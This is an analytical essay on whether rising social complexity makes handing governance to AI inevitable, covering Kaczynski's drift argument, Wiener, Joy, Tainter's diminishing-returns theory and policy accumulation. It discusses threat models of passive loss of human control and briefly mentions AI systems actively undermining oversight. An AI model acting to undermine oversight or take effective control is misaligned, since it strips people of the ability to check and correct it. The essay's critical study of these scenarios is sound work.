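# Does rising social complexity make handing governance to AI inevitable?

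## The argument that complexity will hand control to AI

For several decades, writers on technology have argued that society will become too complex for people to govern, so governments will let machines make more and more of their decisions until the machines are in control, although nobody chose that result. This argument is part of the debate about artificial intelligence (AI) and the loss of human control. Unlike the version familiar from films, it does not assume that machines will rebel.

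The best-known statement of this argument comes from Kaczynski (1995), in *Industrial Society and Its Future*. Theodore Kaczynski was an American terrorist and former assistant professor of mathematics who posted bombs to scientists and technology executives. According to Fleming (2024), in *Searching for Ecoterrorism*, he killed three people and injured 23 between 1978 and 1995. The New York Times and The Washington Post printed his 35,000-word manifesto in September 1995, after he threatened to kill more people unless newspapers published it.

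Kaczynski supposes that computer scientists have built machines that do everything better than people can. As society and its problems grow more complex and machines grow more intelligent, people might let the machines make more of their decisions, simply because those decisions bring better results. In time, the decisions that keep society running could become too complex for people to make intelligently, and then "the machines will be in effective control". People could not switch the machines off, because they would depend on them so heavily that doing so "would amount to suicide".

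Kaczynski expected people to "drift into a position of such dependence" on machines that they would have no practical choice but to accept all the machines' decisions. He did not expect people to hand over power voluntarily or machines to seize it. Each step is sensible at the time, because an official who chooses the better of two decisions does nothing wrong. The passage is more tentative than its reputation suggests, since Kaczynski wrote that humanity "might easily" drift and that the final stage "may" arrive. He also described another possible future, in which a tiny elite keeps control of the large machine systems. That would be grim for everyone else, but humans would still be in control.

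The argument can be judged separately from Kaczynski himself. Moen (2019), in *The Unabomber's Ethics*, traces his call to destroy industrial society to an ethical standard that counts the harms of technology and gives almost no weight to benefits such as vaccines and sewers. The passage about drift does not use that standard. It is a forecast about complexity, machines and dependence, and an admirer of industrial society could accept all of it. But Moen does find a weakness in the forecast. Kaczynski argued in a 2016 book that no society can predict its own behaviour over any long period, which is hard to reconcile with his confidence that only a couple of futures are possible. Anyone who argues from complexity faces the same problem, because the harder society is to understand, the less anyone can know about where its complexity will lead.

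*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay in Wired, brought the passage to a wide public. Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, had read it in 1998 in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, which names the author only on the following page. One of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called the bombings murderous but added that calling Kaczynski a Luddite "does not dismiss his argument". When Joy raised his worries with the computer designer Danny Hillis, Hillis said that people would merge with robots gradually and would get used to the changes. His answer would also fit the drift that Kaczynski described. Joy himself mostly feared engineered organisms, microscopic machines and robots that copy themselves. He believed that people could still change course through "relinquishment", a decision not to develop the most dangerous technologies,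 and he cited the American renunciation of biological weapons as a precedent.

Thirty-five years before the manifesto, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines, raised a related worry about speed. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that a machine can escape its owner's control by acting faster than he can follow, even if it is no cleverer than he is. He granted that people may be able to understand anything they build, but they may understand it only after the machine has finished its task, so that their criticism is "ineffective until long after it is relevant". In his example, a factory owner programmes his plant to make as many bottles as possible, and the unsold bottles bankrupt him before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

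Wiener's factory owner can stop the factory at any moment, but he lacks the information he would need to know that he should. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient with healthy muscles cannot stand because he gets no feedback about the position of his limbs. For Wiener, then, the failure is in the feedback to the person in charge, which people can sometimes repair by slowing the machine or measuring its effects sooner. The people Kaczynski describes have a worse problem, because they could have all the information and still be unable to make sense of it.

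Researchers now call such scenarios "passive" loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses the term for cases where people delegate important decisions to AI systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, or trust the systems so much that they stop checking. In "active" loss of control, the systems themselves work to undermine oversight. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) makes the same distinction and lists competitive pressure and strong trust among the causes of passive loss of control. Related research on "gradual disempowerment" extends the idea from government to the economy and culture.

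### The five premises

Taken apart, the argument has five premises.

1. The problems of governing grow more complex.
2. Human institutions fall behind.
3. Nothing short of AI closes the gap.
4. AI can close it, and governments will be driven to use it.
5. Once AI decides enough, people can neither check it nor withdraw it.

If all five hold, the conclusion is that effective control passes to AI.

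Kaczynski asserted that society's problems would grow more complex, that machines would make better decisions than people, and that people would eventually depend on them. He barely argued for the steps in between. In the passage, he did not show that institutions were falling behind, or that more officials, simpler rules or ordinary computers would fail to help. The claim that problems keep growing more complex is better supported elsewhere, notably by the archaeologist Joseph Tainter's theory that societies add complexity to solve problems.

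The argument needs all five of its premises, so small doubts about each add up. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, granted the ones before it, should give all five together about a 33% chance (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). Governments could still come to depend on AI in other ways. One whose officials were coping well might adopt AI because it is cheap, and later be unable to do without it. Refuting the claim that only AI can close the gap would therefore defeat the argument from complexity but would not reduce this other risk of dependence.

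The last step also rests on an unstated assumption, because people can lose the ability to check or withdraw a system without that system controlling anything. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) gives the example of courts swamped by AI-generated fake evidence, where people lose control of the process but no machine gains it. A state that ran its taxes, courts and power grid through dozens of separate systems might end up with no human or machine in control of the whole. Kaczynski moved from human incapacity to machine control in two consecutive sentences, without considering that possibility.

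### Formal and effective control

Testing this argument requires defining its terms. Governance is the making, applying and enforcing of a society's binding collective decisions by governments and the bodies they empower. Delegation is letting another party do a task or make a decision on one's behalf, within limits one has set, as ministers do with civil servants. Formal control is the legal right to decide, overrule or switch off. Effective control is the practical ability to understand a decision, change it and live with the consequences of stopping the system that makes it. A handover occurs when effective control over governance passes from people to AI systems, whoever keeps formal control.

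Imagine an office that pays disability benefits and gives its software more to do in four stages.

| What the software does | Who can understand a decision | Who can change it | What happens if the office switches the software off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts letters | The caseworker who made it | The caseworker | Letters take longer |
| Recommends decisions | The caseworker, given the file and enough time | The caseworker, by rejecting the recommendation | Staff decide unaided, more slowly |
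| Decides, with appeal to a person | The appeal officer, in appealed cases | The appeal officer, one case at a time | Claims wait while the office hires and trains staff |
| Sets the rules itself | Perhaps nobody in the office | The legislature, by passing its own rules | The office has no current rules of its own to fall back on |

A minister could keep formal control at every stage, with the legal power to overrule any decision and order the software off. But effective control shifts, and it depends on staffing as much as on the stage. Suppose ten caseworkers, each working 40 hours a week, handle 1,000 claims a week, which gives them 24 minutes per claim. The office buys software that recommends decisions, and management then cuts the caseworkers to two. They now have under five minutes per claim, which is enough to sign a recommendation but hardly enough to read a medical file. *Signals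 in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public sources, cites an extreme case from AI-assisted military targeting, in which officers took as little as twenty seconds to approve the system's outputs and used that time mainly to confirm one demographic characteristic.

Appeals give a human official the final decision only in the cases someone brings. People the software wrongly pays have no reason to appeal, and some people it wrongly refuses won't know they could win. The appeal officer therefore sees a skewed sample of the errors. If the same office also had trained staff re-decide a random sample of claims every month, it might have more effective control than an office where two hurried caseworkers sign everything. So how much a government has delegated is a poor measure of how much control it has lost.

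Once the software sets the rules, the office has delegated making collective decisions as well as applying them. Delegation by one office still wouldn't hand control of government to AI, because the legislature could copy another region's rules, hire staff and accept a year of poor results. Kaczynski's conclusion requires government to reach something like the last stage in so many areas that no such fallback remains.

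### What "inevitable" could mean

Near the start of the manifesto, Kaczynski called the loss of dignity and autonomy inevitable if the industrial system survives. Much later he denied that technological progress is inevitable, because he thought a revolution could stop it. The statements are consistent, since the loss depends on the survival of a system he hoped to end. But they show that "inevitable" can be ambiguous. The word has at least four meanings in arguments of this kind, and evidence for one may not support the others.

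In the strictest sense, "inevitable" means that no alternative is possible. To show that handing governance to AI is inevitable in this sense, one would have to establish a general limit on what human institutions can do, however people organise them and whatever ordinary tools they use. Growing backlogs would not be enough, because they show only that present arrangements fail. A single government that coped with comparable complexity and kept its decisions in human hands would refute the claim.

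A weaker claim is that alternatives exist, but people will not accept the drawbacks of any of them. The benefits office could go back to ten caseworkers, which would raise its caseworker wage bill to five times the present level. It could ask the legislature for simpler rules, which would treat some claimants more crudely. Whether people would accept either drawback depends on budgets and voters, so the answer can differ between countries and decades.

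Competition might also remove the choice. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes an economy in which replacing human managers with AI "seems inevitable", because any firm that declined would fall behind at once, and in which each gain in speed forces everyone to use still more AI. Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, relayed one adopter's reasoning in the Federal Reserve's *Capital Framework Conference Fireside Chat Transcript* (2025): a bank that holds back cannot compete with a new bank built around AI, and may cease to exist. Competition makes the handover inevitable only if rivals exist, those who abstain really lose, and no agreement among the rivals would hold. Firms clearly have rivals, but a benefits office does not compete for claimants. Governments do face other kinds of competition, such as war and the contest for investment, but the evidence about banks does not settle how strong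 that pressure is.

Finally, people may call something inevitable when they mean that it will happen unless someone acts. Joy thought roughly this about the technologies he feared. This claim needs only a clear trend and nothing already in place that would halt it, and it would no longer hold if someone intervened successfully. Unlike someone who believes that no alternative is possible, a person who expects the handover by default has a reason to intervene. A chart of rising AI use in government could persuade someone of either view, but it is relevant only to the claim about what will happen by default.

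### Two modern restatements

*The Human Governance Problem* (2023), by the AI researcher Kyrtin Atreides, comes close to calling the handover to AI inevitable in the strictest sense. Atreides argues that people have already built systems too complex for people to manage, even at the scale of a medium-sized city, and that officials who run out of "cognitive bandwidth" fall back on biased mental shortcuts. His examples include the 4,334-page United States tariff schedule and the Colorado River, from which states allocated 15 million acre-feet of water a year, more than the river carries. He rejects hiring consultants as an alternative because they have the same limits as the officials who hire them, and he rejects simplification because it works only while someone can still understand the whole system.

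His examples don't fully support his conclusion. Nobody needs to know the whole tariff schedule, because a customs officer can look up the relevant line. The river's problem is simple enough to state in one sentence, which suggests that the states had trouble agreeing on who should take less water, and that more intelligence might not have helped them.

Atreides recommends advice from artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a machine with at least average human ability across many tasks and with consciousness and free will of its own. It would advise governments "without directly making any governing decisions", and countries would adopt it in waves. His own laboratory was preparing such systems, so he had an interest in the answer. In the benefits office, this would be software that recommends decisions to officials. But if human minds fall short of the problem by orders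 of magnitude, officials cannot check the advice either. Altman raised that case at the same conference, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI CEO reveals dramatic cost reductions at Federal Reserve conference*. He imagined a president who can do no better than follow an AI's recommendation and cannot really understand it, though such a president would still hold every formal power of the office.

Carl Pabo, a biologist who gave up a tenured post at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to study these problems, shares much of the diagnosis but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He describes a "complexity trap" in which technologies interact in ways that no expert, voter or leader can follow, and fixes create new problems. The chemicals that replaced those responsible for the ozone hole turned out to be dangerous greenhouse gases. In the Mail & Guardian's *Escaping the complexity trap we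 set ourselves* (2020), Pabo writes that escape will take "more than a technical fix". He wants companies to assess risks during research, development and deployment, and he wants "gating mechanisms", precautionary checks that apply when a technology first appears. He also wants developers to repay society for the costs of the complexity they add, including the public time and attention spent dealing with the resulting problems. *Civilization and the Complexity Trap*, a longer version of the essay, adds the aim of keeping complexity at a level that people can still govern.

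Pabo offers little evidence that new problems arrive faster than governments solve old ones. *How Complexity Threatens the Social Contract* lists forty problems facing the United States, from climate change to gerrymandering, but a list from a single date cannot show whether problems are accumulating. That would also require a count of the problems governments solved over time. If his proposals to cap complexity worked, the claim that only AI can close the gap would be false. But he gives no example of a society that has capped its complexity this way, and every gate he proposes would need its own rules, inspectors and appeals.

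## What social complexity is and why its returns diminish

Joseph Tainter makes the best-developed case for the first premise, that the problems of governing grow more complex. In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), he argued that societies eventually put more and more resources into solutions that achieve less and less. His theory supports the premise only if complexity has a definite meaning and has risen.

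*Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse* (Bardi, Falsini and Perissi, 2018) quotes Tainter's original definition, which covers a society's size, the number and variety of its parts, the number of specialised roles people fill, and the variety of arrangements that hold the society together. In *Social complexity and sustainability* (2006), Tainter left out size and defined complexity by how differentiated a society's structure and behaviour are and how tightly organisation constrains them. Social complexity here means how many different roles, organisations and rules a society has and how strongly they depend on one another, which is close to Tainter's later definition.

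A society can grow without becoming more complex. A thousand farming households that grow their own food and settle their own quarrels are no more complex than a hundred. A port with the same number of households, but with pilots, insurers, customs officers and a court for cargo disputes, is far more complex, because a strike at the customs house would soon leave the pilots and insurers without work. Complexity also differs from wealth. A country that finds oil can become rich with few new kinds of office, and the Roman government became more complex while it was short of money. Complexity differs from speed too, since a tax office that pays refunds in a day instead of a month may use the same forms and staff.

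Barnett (2023), in *The Problem with the Concept of Complexity*, distinguishes complex systems from complicated ones. Both have many connected parts, but only complex systems have emergent properties, which come from the way the parts fit together. The American tariff schedule that Atreides cites is mostly complicated, because an official can rewrite the line on bicycles without changing the line on cheese. A pension system is complex, because if a government raises the retirement age, some older workers will claim disability benefits instead, and employers may hire fewer young people.

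Scholars do not agree on one definition of social complexity. Barnett counts more than 40 ways of measuring complexity. The physicist Yaneer Bar-Yam, for instance, measures it by how much information it takes to describe a system. Barnett doubts that anyone can say whether the Roman Empire was more complex than Ming China. He thinks the concept works best for large differences, such as that between a foraging society and an industrial one.

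### Two attempts to measure it

In *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity*, Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2018) made the most ambitious attempt to measure social complexity. They built Seshat, a database of historical and archaeological information, to test whether the different features of complex societies develop together. They divided the world into ten regions and chose three areas in each: one where centralised states appeared early, one where they appeared late and one in between. For each area, they recorded every society they could identify at 100-year intervals, from the beginnings of farming (as early as 9600 BCE) to as late as 1900, for a total of 414 societies.

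The team worked with historians and archaeologists to code 51 variables for these societies, such as whether they had professional judges or examinations for bureaucrats. They combined the variables into nine characteristics: population, territory, the size of the largest city, levels of hierarchy, government, infrastructure, writing and record-keeping, specialised texts, and money. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of these characteristics that captures the most variation between societies.

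A single such sum captured 77.2% of the variation, although Turchin and his colleagues had expected to need two, one for size and hierarchy and another for everything else. Every characteristic correlated with every other, with coefficients from 0.49 to 0.88. They checked whether the pattern held worldwide by leaving out one region at a time and predicting its societies' characteristics from relationships found in the rest. On their scale, 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than guessing the average. The median score was 0.91 for North America but only 0.08 for Southeast Asia. Scores tended to be lowest in regions with few societies to predict.

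These results support the historical part of the premise. Over thousands of years, societies in widely separated places acquired officials, records, laws and money together, and their scores generally rose. But three of the nine characteristics measure size, which Tainter's later definition leaves out, and size correlates so closely with the other six that the data can hardly separate them. Seshat also captures the variety of a society's parts much better than their dependence on one another. For example, it records whether a society had courts and bureaucrats, but not how much the courts depended on the bureaucrats.

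Miranda and Freeman (2020) read similar data differently. In *The two types of society*, they analysed 271 past societies using an improved dataset derived from Seshat and found two clearly separate groups, with five smaller clusters inside them. If so, societies may have jumped from one type to another rather than climbed steadily along a single scale. Few studies offer an independent check. A review of quantitative history, *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, found eight quantitative works on the evolution of social complexity, six of which drew on Seshat.

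Seshat's coverage ends at 1900, before most of the growth in government that worries people today. *Complex Societies and the Growth of the Law* (Katz, Coupette and colleagues, 2020) covers a much shorter and more recent period. The researchers suspected that a more diverse and interconnected society might produce more diverse and interconnected rules. To examine the rules, they took yearly copies of all US and German federal statutes from 1994 to 2018 and treated each copy as a network, with chapters, sections and paragraphs as the points and cross-references as the links between them. The table gives their counts, and the last row is calculated from those counts by division.

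| | US 1994 | US 2018 | Change | Germany 1994 | Germany 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 14.0 million | 21.2 million | +51% | 4.5 million | 7.4 million | +64% |
| Structural elements | 452,400 | 828,100 | +83% | 120,600 | 161,400 | +34% |
| Cross-references | 58,000 | 88,600 | +53% | 76,900 | 139,100 | +81% |
| Cross-references per 1,000 words | 4.1 | 4.2 | +1% | 17.1 | 18.8 | +10% |

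Both countries already had fully developed legal systems in 1994, so growth of more than half in 24 years is striking. American statutes became longer and more finely divided, but cross-references per thousand words hardly changed. German statutes also became more densely connected. Since complexity includes dependence between the parts, the German figures are better evidence of rising complexity than the American ones, although Katz and colleagues point out that splitting a law into more pieces also makes it harder to navigate.

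Law on social welfare and financial regulation grew fastest in both countries, and tax, environmental and immigration law also grew strongly. The number of German federal acts rose from about 1,550 in 1994 to over 1,800 in 2005, and the government then deliberately cut it back to about 1,550 by 2011. Even so, German statutes contained 64% more words in 2018 than in 1994, so a government can repeal hundreds of laws without reducing the total length of its law.

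Katz and his colleagues left out regulations, court decisions and American and German state laws, and they could not show that changes in society had caused the growth. A follow-up, *Measuring Law Over Time* (2021), added federal regulations for 1998 to 2019 but again left the causes to later research. The law may have grown because legislators find it easier to add a clause than to delete one. The number of policies governments have adopted has risen too, but that is also a count of what governments produce.

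Neither Seshat nor the statute study measures whether the problems became harder, what resources the added organisation took, or what people gained from it. This matters because some complexity solves problems. A long pension law, for example, may be one reason poverty in old age is easier to deal with than it was a century ago. Rising complexity gives governments more to look after, but that does not mean they are falling behind. Tainter's theory is an attempt to predict when they will fall behind.

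### How returns diminish

Tainter saw societies as problem-solving organisations. When harvests fail, neighbours invade or rivers silt up, people respond by creating a new office, training specialists, writing rules or gathering information. According to Tainter, they do this because it usually works and because they can quickly build on what they already have. He did not think people like complexity for its own sake. Humans lived without it for most of their existence, and he noted that many subsistence farmers still work only a few hours a day when they could produce more.

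People avoid complexity when they can because maintaining it takes continuing work and resources. Someone has to feed the specialists, pay the officials and keep the records every year, even when no new problem arises. Before people used fossil fuels, a more complex society generally meant more work for everyone. Communication adds to that work. Ten people can form 45 pairs who might need to consult each other, and a hundred people can form 4,950. Tainter's *Excerpts from the Collapse of Complex Societies* cites the archaeologist Gregory Johnson's finding that the burden of communication grows faster than the group, until people can no longer process the information well and a hierarchy develops to handle it. The hierarchy helps, but it adds managers whom others must support.

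People also tend to try cheap solutions first. A benefits office that wants to stop fraud might begin by checking claimants against the register of deaths, which costs little and stops many false payments. Next it might compare claimants' incomes with tax records, which requires an agreement with another agency and staff to resolve mismatches. If fraud persists, it might send inspectors to people's homes, and later set up a unit to check the inspectors. Each measure could be a reasonable response to the fraud that remains, but each would cost more than the last and catch less.

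Economists call the gain from one more unit of effort its marginal return. Tainter's central claim is that the marginal return on complexity eventually falls, and he supports it with figures from many fields. A 1924 Soviet study found that the first two years of schooling raised workers' skills by an average of 14.5% a year, the third year by 8%, and the fourth to sixth by 4–5% a year. American dairy farmers increased the yield of each cow by half between 1850 and 1910, but their output per unit of labour fell by 17.5%. In 1958 the United States needed twice as many scientists and engineers as in 1946 to produce the same number of patent applications, according to Sabin Roman's 2023 review of collapse theories, in *Theories and Models*.

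Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Tainter reports that the productivity of American health care fell by nearly 60% between 1930 and 1982. His index divides life expectancy by the share of national income spent on health. Suppose a country raises that share from 4% to 10% while life expectancy rises from 60 to 75. The index falls by half, from 15 to 7.5, even though people live 15 years longer and might consider the money well spent. A fall in the index means that the average return fell, but it doesn't establish that the extra spending was a mistake. The index also covers only medicine. Tainter offers much less measurement of what extra officials or rules achieve, which is the evidence an argument about governance most needs.

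In the last stage of decline in Tainter's theory, falling returns on complexity leave a society vulnerable. It has spent its reserves on everyday running costs, so it has little left to respond to a drought or invasion. Meanwhile, taxpayers see roads decay and frontiers weaken as their taxes rise, and some provinces or classes begin to think they would do better on their own. A shock that the society would once have survived can now break it up. Tainter defines collapse as a rapid loss of an established level of complexity, and he thinks it makes economic sense for many of the people involved, because they no longer have to support an expensive government that does little for them.

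Tainter adds that a weakened state collapses into something simpler only if no strong neighbour is ready to absorb it. Where several comparable states compete, none can safely give up its army or administration, however poor the return. He thinks this explains why the rival Maya centres all kept up their spending and then collapsed within a few decades of one another.

### An invented example

The theory is easier to follow with numbers. Suppose that a society has C units of complexity, each of which might be an office with its staff and rules. The benefit it gets from them all is 100 times the square root of C, and each unit costs 10. These figures are invented and describe no real society. The net benefit is then

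N = 100√C − 10C.

The marginal benefit, or what one more unit adds, is approximately 50/√C.

| Complexity (C) | Total benefit | Total cost | Net benefit | Marginal benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 90 | 50.0 |
| 9 | 300 | 90 | 210 | 16.7 |
| 25 | 500 | 250 | 250 | 10.0 |
| 64 | 800 | 640 | 160 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 5.0 |

The marginal benefit falls from the first unit, but net benefit keeps growing as long as each unit adds more than its cost of 10. Net benefit peaks at 250 when C is 25. Beyond that point, further complexity leaves the society worse off, although the total benefit continues to rise. At C = 100 its institutions produce twice as much as they did at the peak, but running them uses up all of it. Evidence of diminishing returns alone therefore does not show that a society is too complex, because the last unit may still have added more than it cost.

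Now suppose an invasion costs the society 200. At C = 25, it can pay this out of its net benefit and have 50 left. At C = 64, it is 40 short and has to borrow, raise taxes or debase its coins. If it could cut its complexity from 64 back to 25, it would lose 300 in benefits but save 390 in costs, and could then cover the cost of the invasion.

In *Your Book Review*, a review of Tainter's book on the blog Astral Codex Ten, an anonymous reader asks why a society doesn't just stop adding complexity at the best point. Tainter's answer in the book is that new stresses keep arriving, and that people in densely settled societies can't disperse to escape them as foragers can. The reviewer calls this answer the book's greatest flaw. It explains why a society keeps facing problems, but not why it keeps choosing solutions whose burdens outweigh their benefits.

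Tainter's later paper gives a better answer. In a hierarchy, he writes, the benefits of complexity often go to those at the top, while people at the bottom bear most of the costs, which decision-makers may not even see. Suppose the officials in the invented society who decide on each new unit get its whole benefit but bear only half its cost, or 5. They will keep adding units until the marginal benefit falls to 5, which happens at C = 100, where society as a whole gains nothing. The reviewer suggests that governments also find it hard to reduce complexity because citizens come to expect whatever the state already provides, and because each new tax rule creates work for people who look for loopholes and for officials who close them.

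### Rome and Byzantium

Tainter's main historical case is the Western Roman Empire. Conquest paid best at the beginning, when the Romans seized the accumulated wealth of the defeated. Afterwards they had to govern and defend each province for centuries with taxes on its yearly harvests. These taxes barely covered ordinary administration, so wars were hard to pay for. In 64 AD, facing a war in the east and the rebuilding of Rome after the Great Fire, the emperor Nero cut the silver in the denarius, the main silver coin, from 98% to 93%. Later emperors cut it further, and within two centuries the currency was worthless.

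Between 235 and 284, the empire had 26 legitimate emperors and perhaps 50 usurpers, and foreign and civil wars nearly destroyed it. Diocletian and Constantine rescued it with a larger and more elaborate government. They doubled the army, raised taxes, conscripted labour, dictated people's occupations and made whole villages liable for their members' taxes. This spending brought the Romans no new territory or wealth and only preserved what they already had. Many peasants abandoned their land to escape the taxes, and the population could not recover from earlier plagues. In 476, Germanic troops whom the government could no longer pay overthrew the last emperor in Italy.

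In support of this reading, Tainter notes that Rome survived terrible defeats in its war against Hannibal in the third century BC, but the battle of Hadrianople in 378 AD badly weakened it, even though its losses there were smaller relative to its size and wealth. He also argues that the Germanic kingdoms that replaced the empire dealt with similar invasions at lower cost. In his account, the Romans had reached a point where a simpler order gave them more for what it cost.

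The eastern half of the empire, the Byzantine Empire, survived. In 541 plague reached the Mediterranean and killed between a quarter and a third of the population. In the seventh century the Byzantines lost Syria, Palestine and Egypt, their richest provinces, to Arab armies. They had too few taxpayers left to copy Diocletian. The emperor Heraclius had already halved military pay in 616. Around 659 the government halved it again and still could not afford to pay the army, so it gave soldiers land in exchange for hereditary military service.

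As a result, the state needed less bureaucracy to collect taxes and pay troops, and it merged the civil administration of the provinces into the army. Tainter calls such deliberate simplification truly rare in the history of complex societies. Soldiers now helped produce food, and they fought better because they were defending their own farms. The Byzantines regained Greece and the southern Balkans in the eighth century, nearly doubled their empire after 840, and by the early eleventh century were the leading power in Europe and the Near East.

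Few people today would welcome a simplification like the Byzantines', in which cities in Anatolia shrank to fortified hilltops and most education ended at basic reading and arithmetic. The Byzantines simplified only after losing much of their revenue, so their case is weak evidence about whether a government that still has money would do the same. But it does show that a state under pressure can survive without becoming more complex.

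Tainter's example of a third outcome is European warfare since the fifteenth century. Several states increased their armies tenfold between 1500 and 1700, and Spain's debts rose by 3,000% in the century after 1556, yet the fighting on land mostly ended in stalemate. The Europeans did not collapse, because they found new resources to sustain their complexity, first in overseas colonies and later in coal and other fuels. In the invented example, a discovery that halved the cost of each unit to 5 would move the best level of complexity from 25 to 100 and raise the greatest net benefit from 250 to 500. A society at 100 units, which had been on the point of ruin, would then be at the best level. Tainter insists that the Europeans were lucky as well as ingenious, since the new resources had to exist before anyone could find them.

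### Rival explanations and the problem of testing

The theory is hard to refute because it can explain whatever happens to a state. Collapse means that returns had declined too far, and survival means that the state simplified or found new resources. A proper test would measure a society's returns before looking at what happened to it, but hardly anyone has the data. *A dynamic network model of societal complexity and resilience* (2021), which turns Tainter's ideas into a simulation, acknowledges that evidence on how complexity changes over time is scarce.

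Tainter has explained Byzantium's survival in two ways. In 1988 he argued that it could not collapse as the West had because a rival, the Sassanian Empire of Persia, would have taken it over. In 2006 he credited its recovery to simplification. Both explanations could be right, since a strong neighbour may prevent a collapse and a cheaper army may make recovery possible. But a theory that fits either explanation is little help in predicting what the next state in trouble will do.

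Tainter's clearest prediction has fared badly. In his 1988 book he argued that complex societies now fill the world, so any future collapse will be global rather than confined to one nation. The Soviet Union broke up three years later, and the Astral Codex Ten reviewer counts this against the prediction. Tainter's defenders could reply that the successor states kept their ministries, courts and armies, so the region changed regimes without losing most of its complexity. Without a measure of the region's complexity before and after the breakup, the answer depends on how one defines "collapse".

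Some scholars attribute societal breakdown to causes other than complexity. In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Luke Kemp argues that elites extract more and more wealth from everyone else, and that the resulting inequality leaves societies too fragile to withstand shocks. Peter Turchin, who led the Seshat study, helped develop structural-demographic theory, which explains rebellions and revolutions by the combined effects of population growth, competition within the elite and the condition of the state. Roman argues that class conflict cannot by itself explain why a society broke down when it did, because such conflict is present throughout the society's history. This objection is less damaging to a theory like Kemp's, in which the harm accumulates.

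Tainter replies that his theory holds whether officials serve the public or protect a ruling class, because complexity uses resources and brings returns in either case. But the difference matters a great deal for the argument about AI. If Kemp is right, the trouble comes from who benefits from government, not from a shortage of human ability to handle complex problems. Extra intelligence would not fix that, and a more capable administration serving the same elite might only extract wealth more efficiently.

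Resource depletion offers another explanation. Bardi and colleagues point out that Tainter's 1988 book never mentions the depletion of Rome's silver and gold mines in Spain. Emperors may have put less silver in their coins because silver was scarcer, and not only because the bureaucracy cost too much. Roman mining did collapse during the crisis of the third century, which could have contributed to the shortage but could also have been an effect of the wars. Sabin Roman answers resource theories in general by noting that societies usually respond to scarcity with more organisation, as Tainter would also expect, so scarcity alone cannot explain why they fail.

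Bardi and his colleagues nevertheless think that their own model supports Tainter. It has four stocks: natural resources, the economy, bureaucracy and pollution. The economy uses up resources, part of the economy turns into bureaucracy, and every stock generates pollution. The flow between two stocks is proportional to the size of each, and bureaucracy also makes production more efficient, so that

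production = k × resources × economy × (1 + bureaucracy),

where k is a constant. With resources that do not renew themselves, production first rises as bureaucracy grows and then falls. When the team plotted one against the other, the curve resembled the one that Tainter had drawn by hand. It also did not run backwards. Cutting the bureaucracy during the decline did not restore the earlier level of production, because the resources were gone.

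The resemblance is weaker support than it seems. A simpler model, with only resources and an economy and no separate bureaucracy, produced an even closer match. Running out of a resource is therefore enough to produce the curve, so the curve is poor evidence that complexity was to blame. The real-world examples have the same weakness. American whaling between 1820 and 1880 and Japanese fishing between 1962 and 2000 followed similar curves, but the problem in those industries was catching too many animals rather than excessive complexity. The fuller model also implies that simplifying too late will not help, whereas Tainter's Byzantines recovered after losing their richest provinces. The difference may be that farmland, unlike a silver mine, yields again every year.

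It is also unclear how well a theory drawn largely from ancient empires applies to modern states. *Computing, Complexity and Degrowth* (2025) notes that the societies Tainter studied were much smaller and simpler than today's, and that modern economies rely on innovation, which by Tainter's account can delay the decline in returns. Innovation may not do so indefinitely, because research may itself have diminishing returns. Roman cites an estimate that the efficiency of pharmaceutical research fell by a factor of 100 between 1950 and 2010.

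At most, Tainter's theory supports the argument from complexity by giving a plausible reason why governments would come under pressure, as each new problem takes more resources to solve. It leaves open whether they will simplify, collapse or find new resources, and it does not address delegating decisions to machines. Tainter comes closest to that subject when he discusses the American armed forces since the 1970s, which became far more complex by linking weapons to sensors, satellites and software. He argues that they also saved money, because accurate weapons waste less ammunition and need fewer people to operate them. In his terms, the new technology raised the return on complexity, much as coal once did. He does not discuss whether a person or a computer should choose the targets.

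## Why governments fall behind their own rules

Tainter's theory gives a reason to expect governments to come under pressure. The second premise of the argument from complexity is that governments fall behind because their work grows faster than their capacity to do it. Political scientists made a similar prediction half a century ago.

In 1975 the British political scientist Anthony King observed that people had once looked to God to order the world, then to the market, and now looked to government. In the same year Michel Crozier, Samuel Huntington and Joji Watanuki warned that democracies were becoming harder to govern. Supporters of this "overload" thesis thought this was happening because citizens held the state responsible for more and more of their lives, and parties competed for votes by promising to do what citizens asked. They expected that governments would lose the ability to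 make effective decisions and lose the public's faith, and that democracy itself might decline.

Governments kept making decisions and passed more laws than before, even as economic growth slowed. In the 1980s and 1990s they provided fewer services themselves and regulated private firms more, which shifted much of the cost to the firms. The overload theorists had not foreseen this way of easing the load. But officials still had to issue permits under the new regulations, inspect sites and pursue offenders. More recent research finds much more overload in the agencies that carry out policies than in the cabinets and parliaments that adopt them.

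### Why duties grow faster than staff

Christoph Knill, a political scientist at the University of Munich, uses the term "policy accumulation" for the way governments keep adding policies and seldom remove old ones. He reports in a European Research Council profile, *When policies pile up* (Goltings, 2026), that his team found an overall trend of accumulation in the 25 countries it studied.

*Bureaucratic Overload and Organizational Policy Triage*, a chapter of *Triage Bureaucracy* (Knill, Steinebach and Zink, 2025), attributes much of this to politicians' incentives. Suppose a minister announces a new permit for storing farm slurry. Voters see at once that she is doing something about dirty rivers. Paying for inspectors earns her much less credit, because few voters will connect a cleaner river with an old budget decision. She may also have left office before anyone notices that nobody checks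 the permits. If local councils have to do the checking, she can blame them when it fails. Repealing an older permit to make room would anger whoever benefits from it, which is one reason to doubt the "one-in-one-out" schemes that many governments have adopted.

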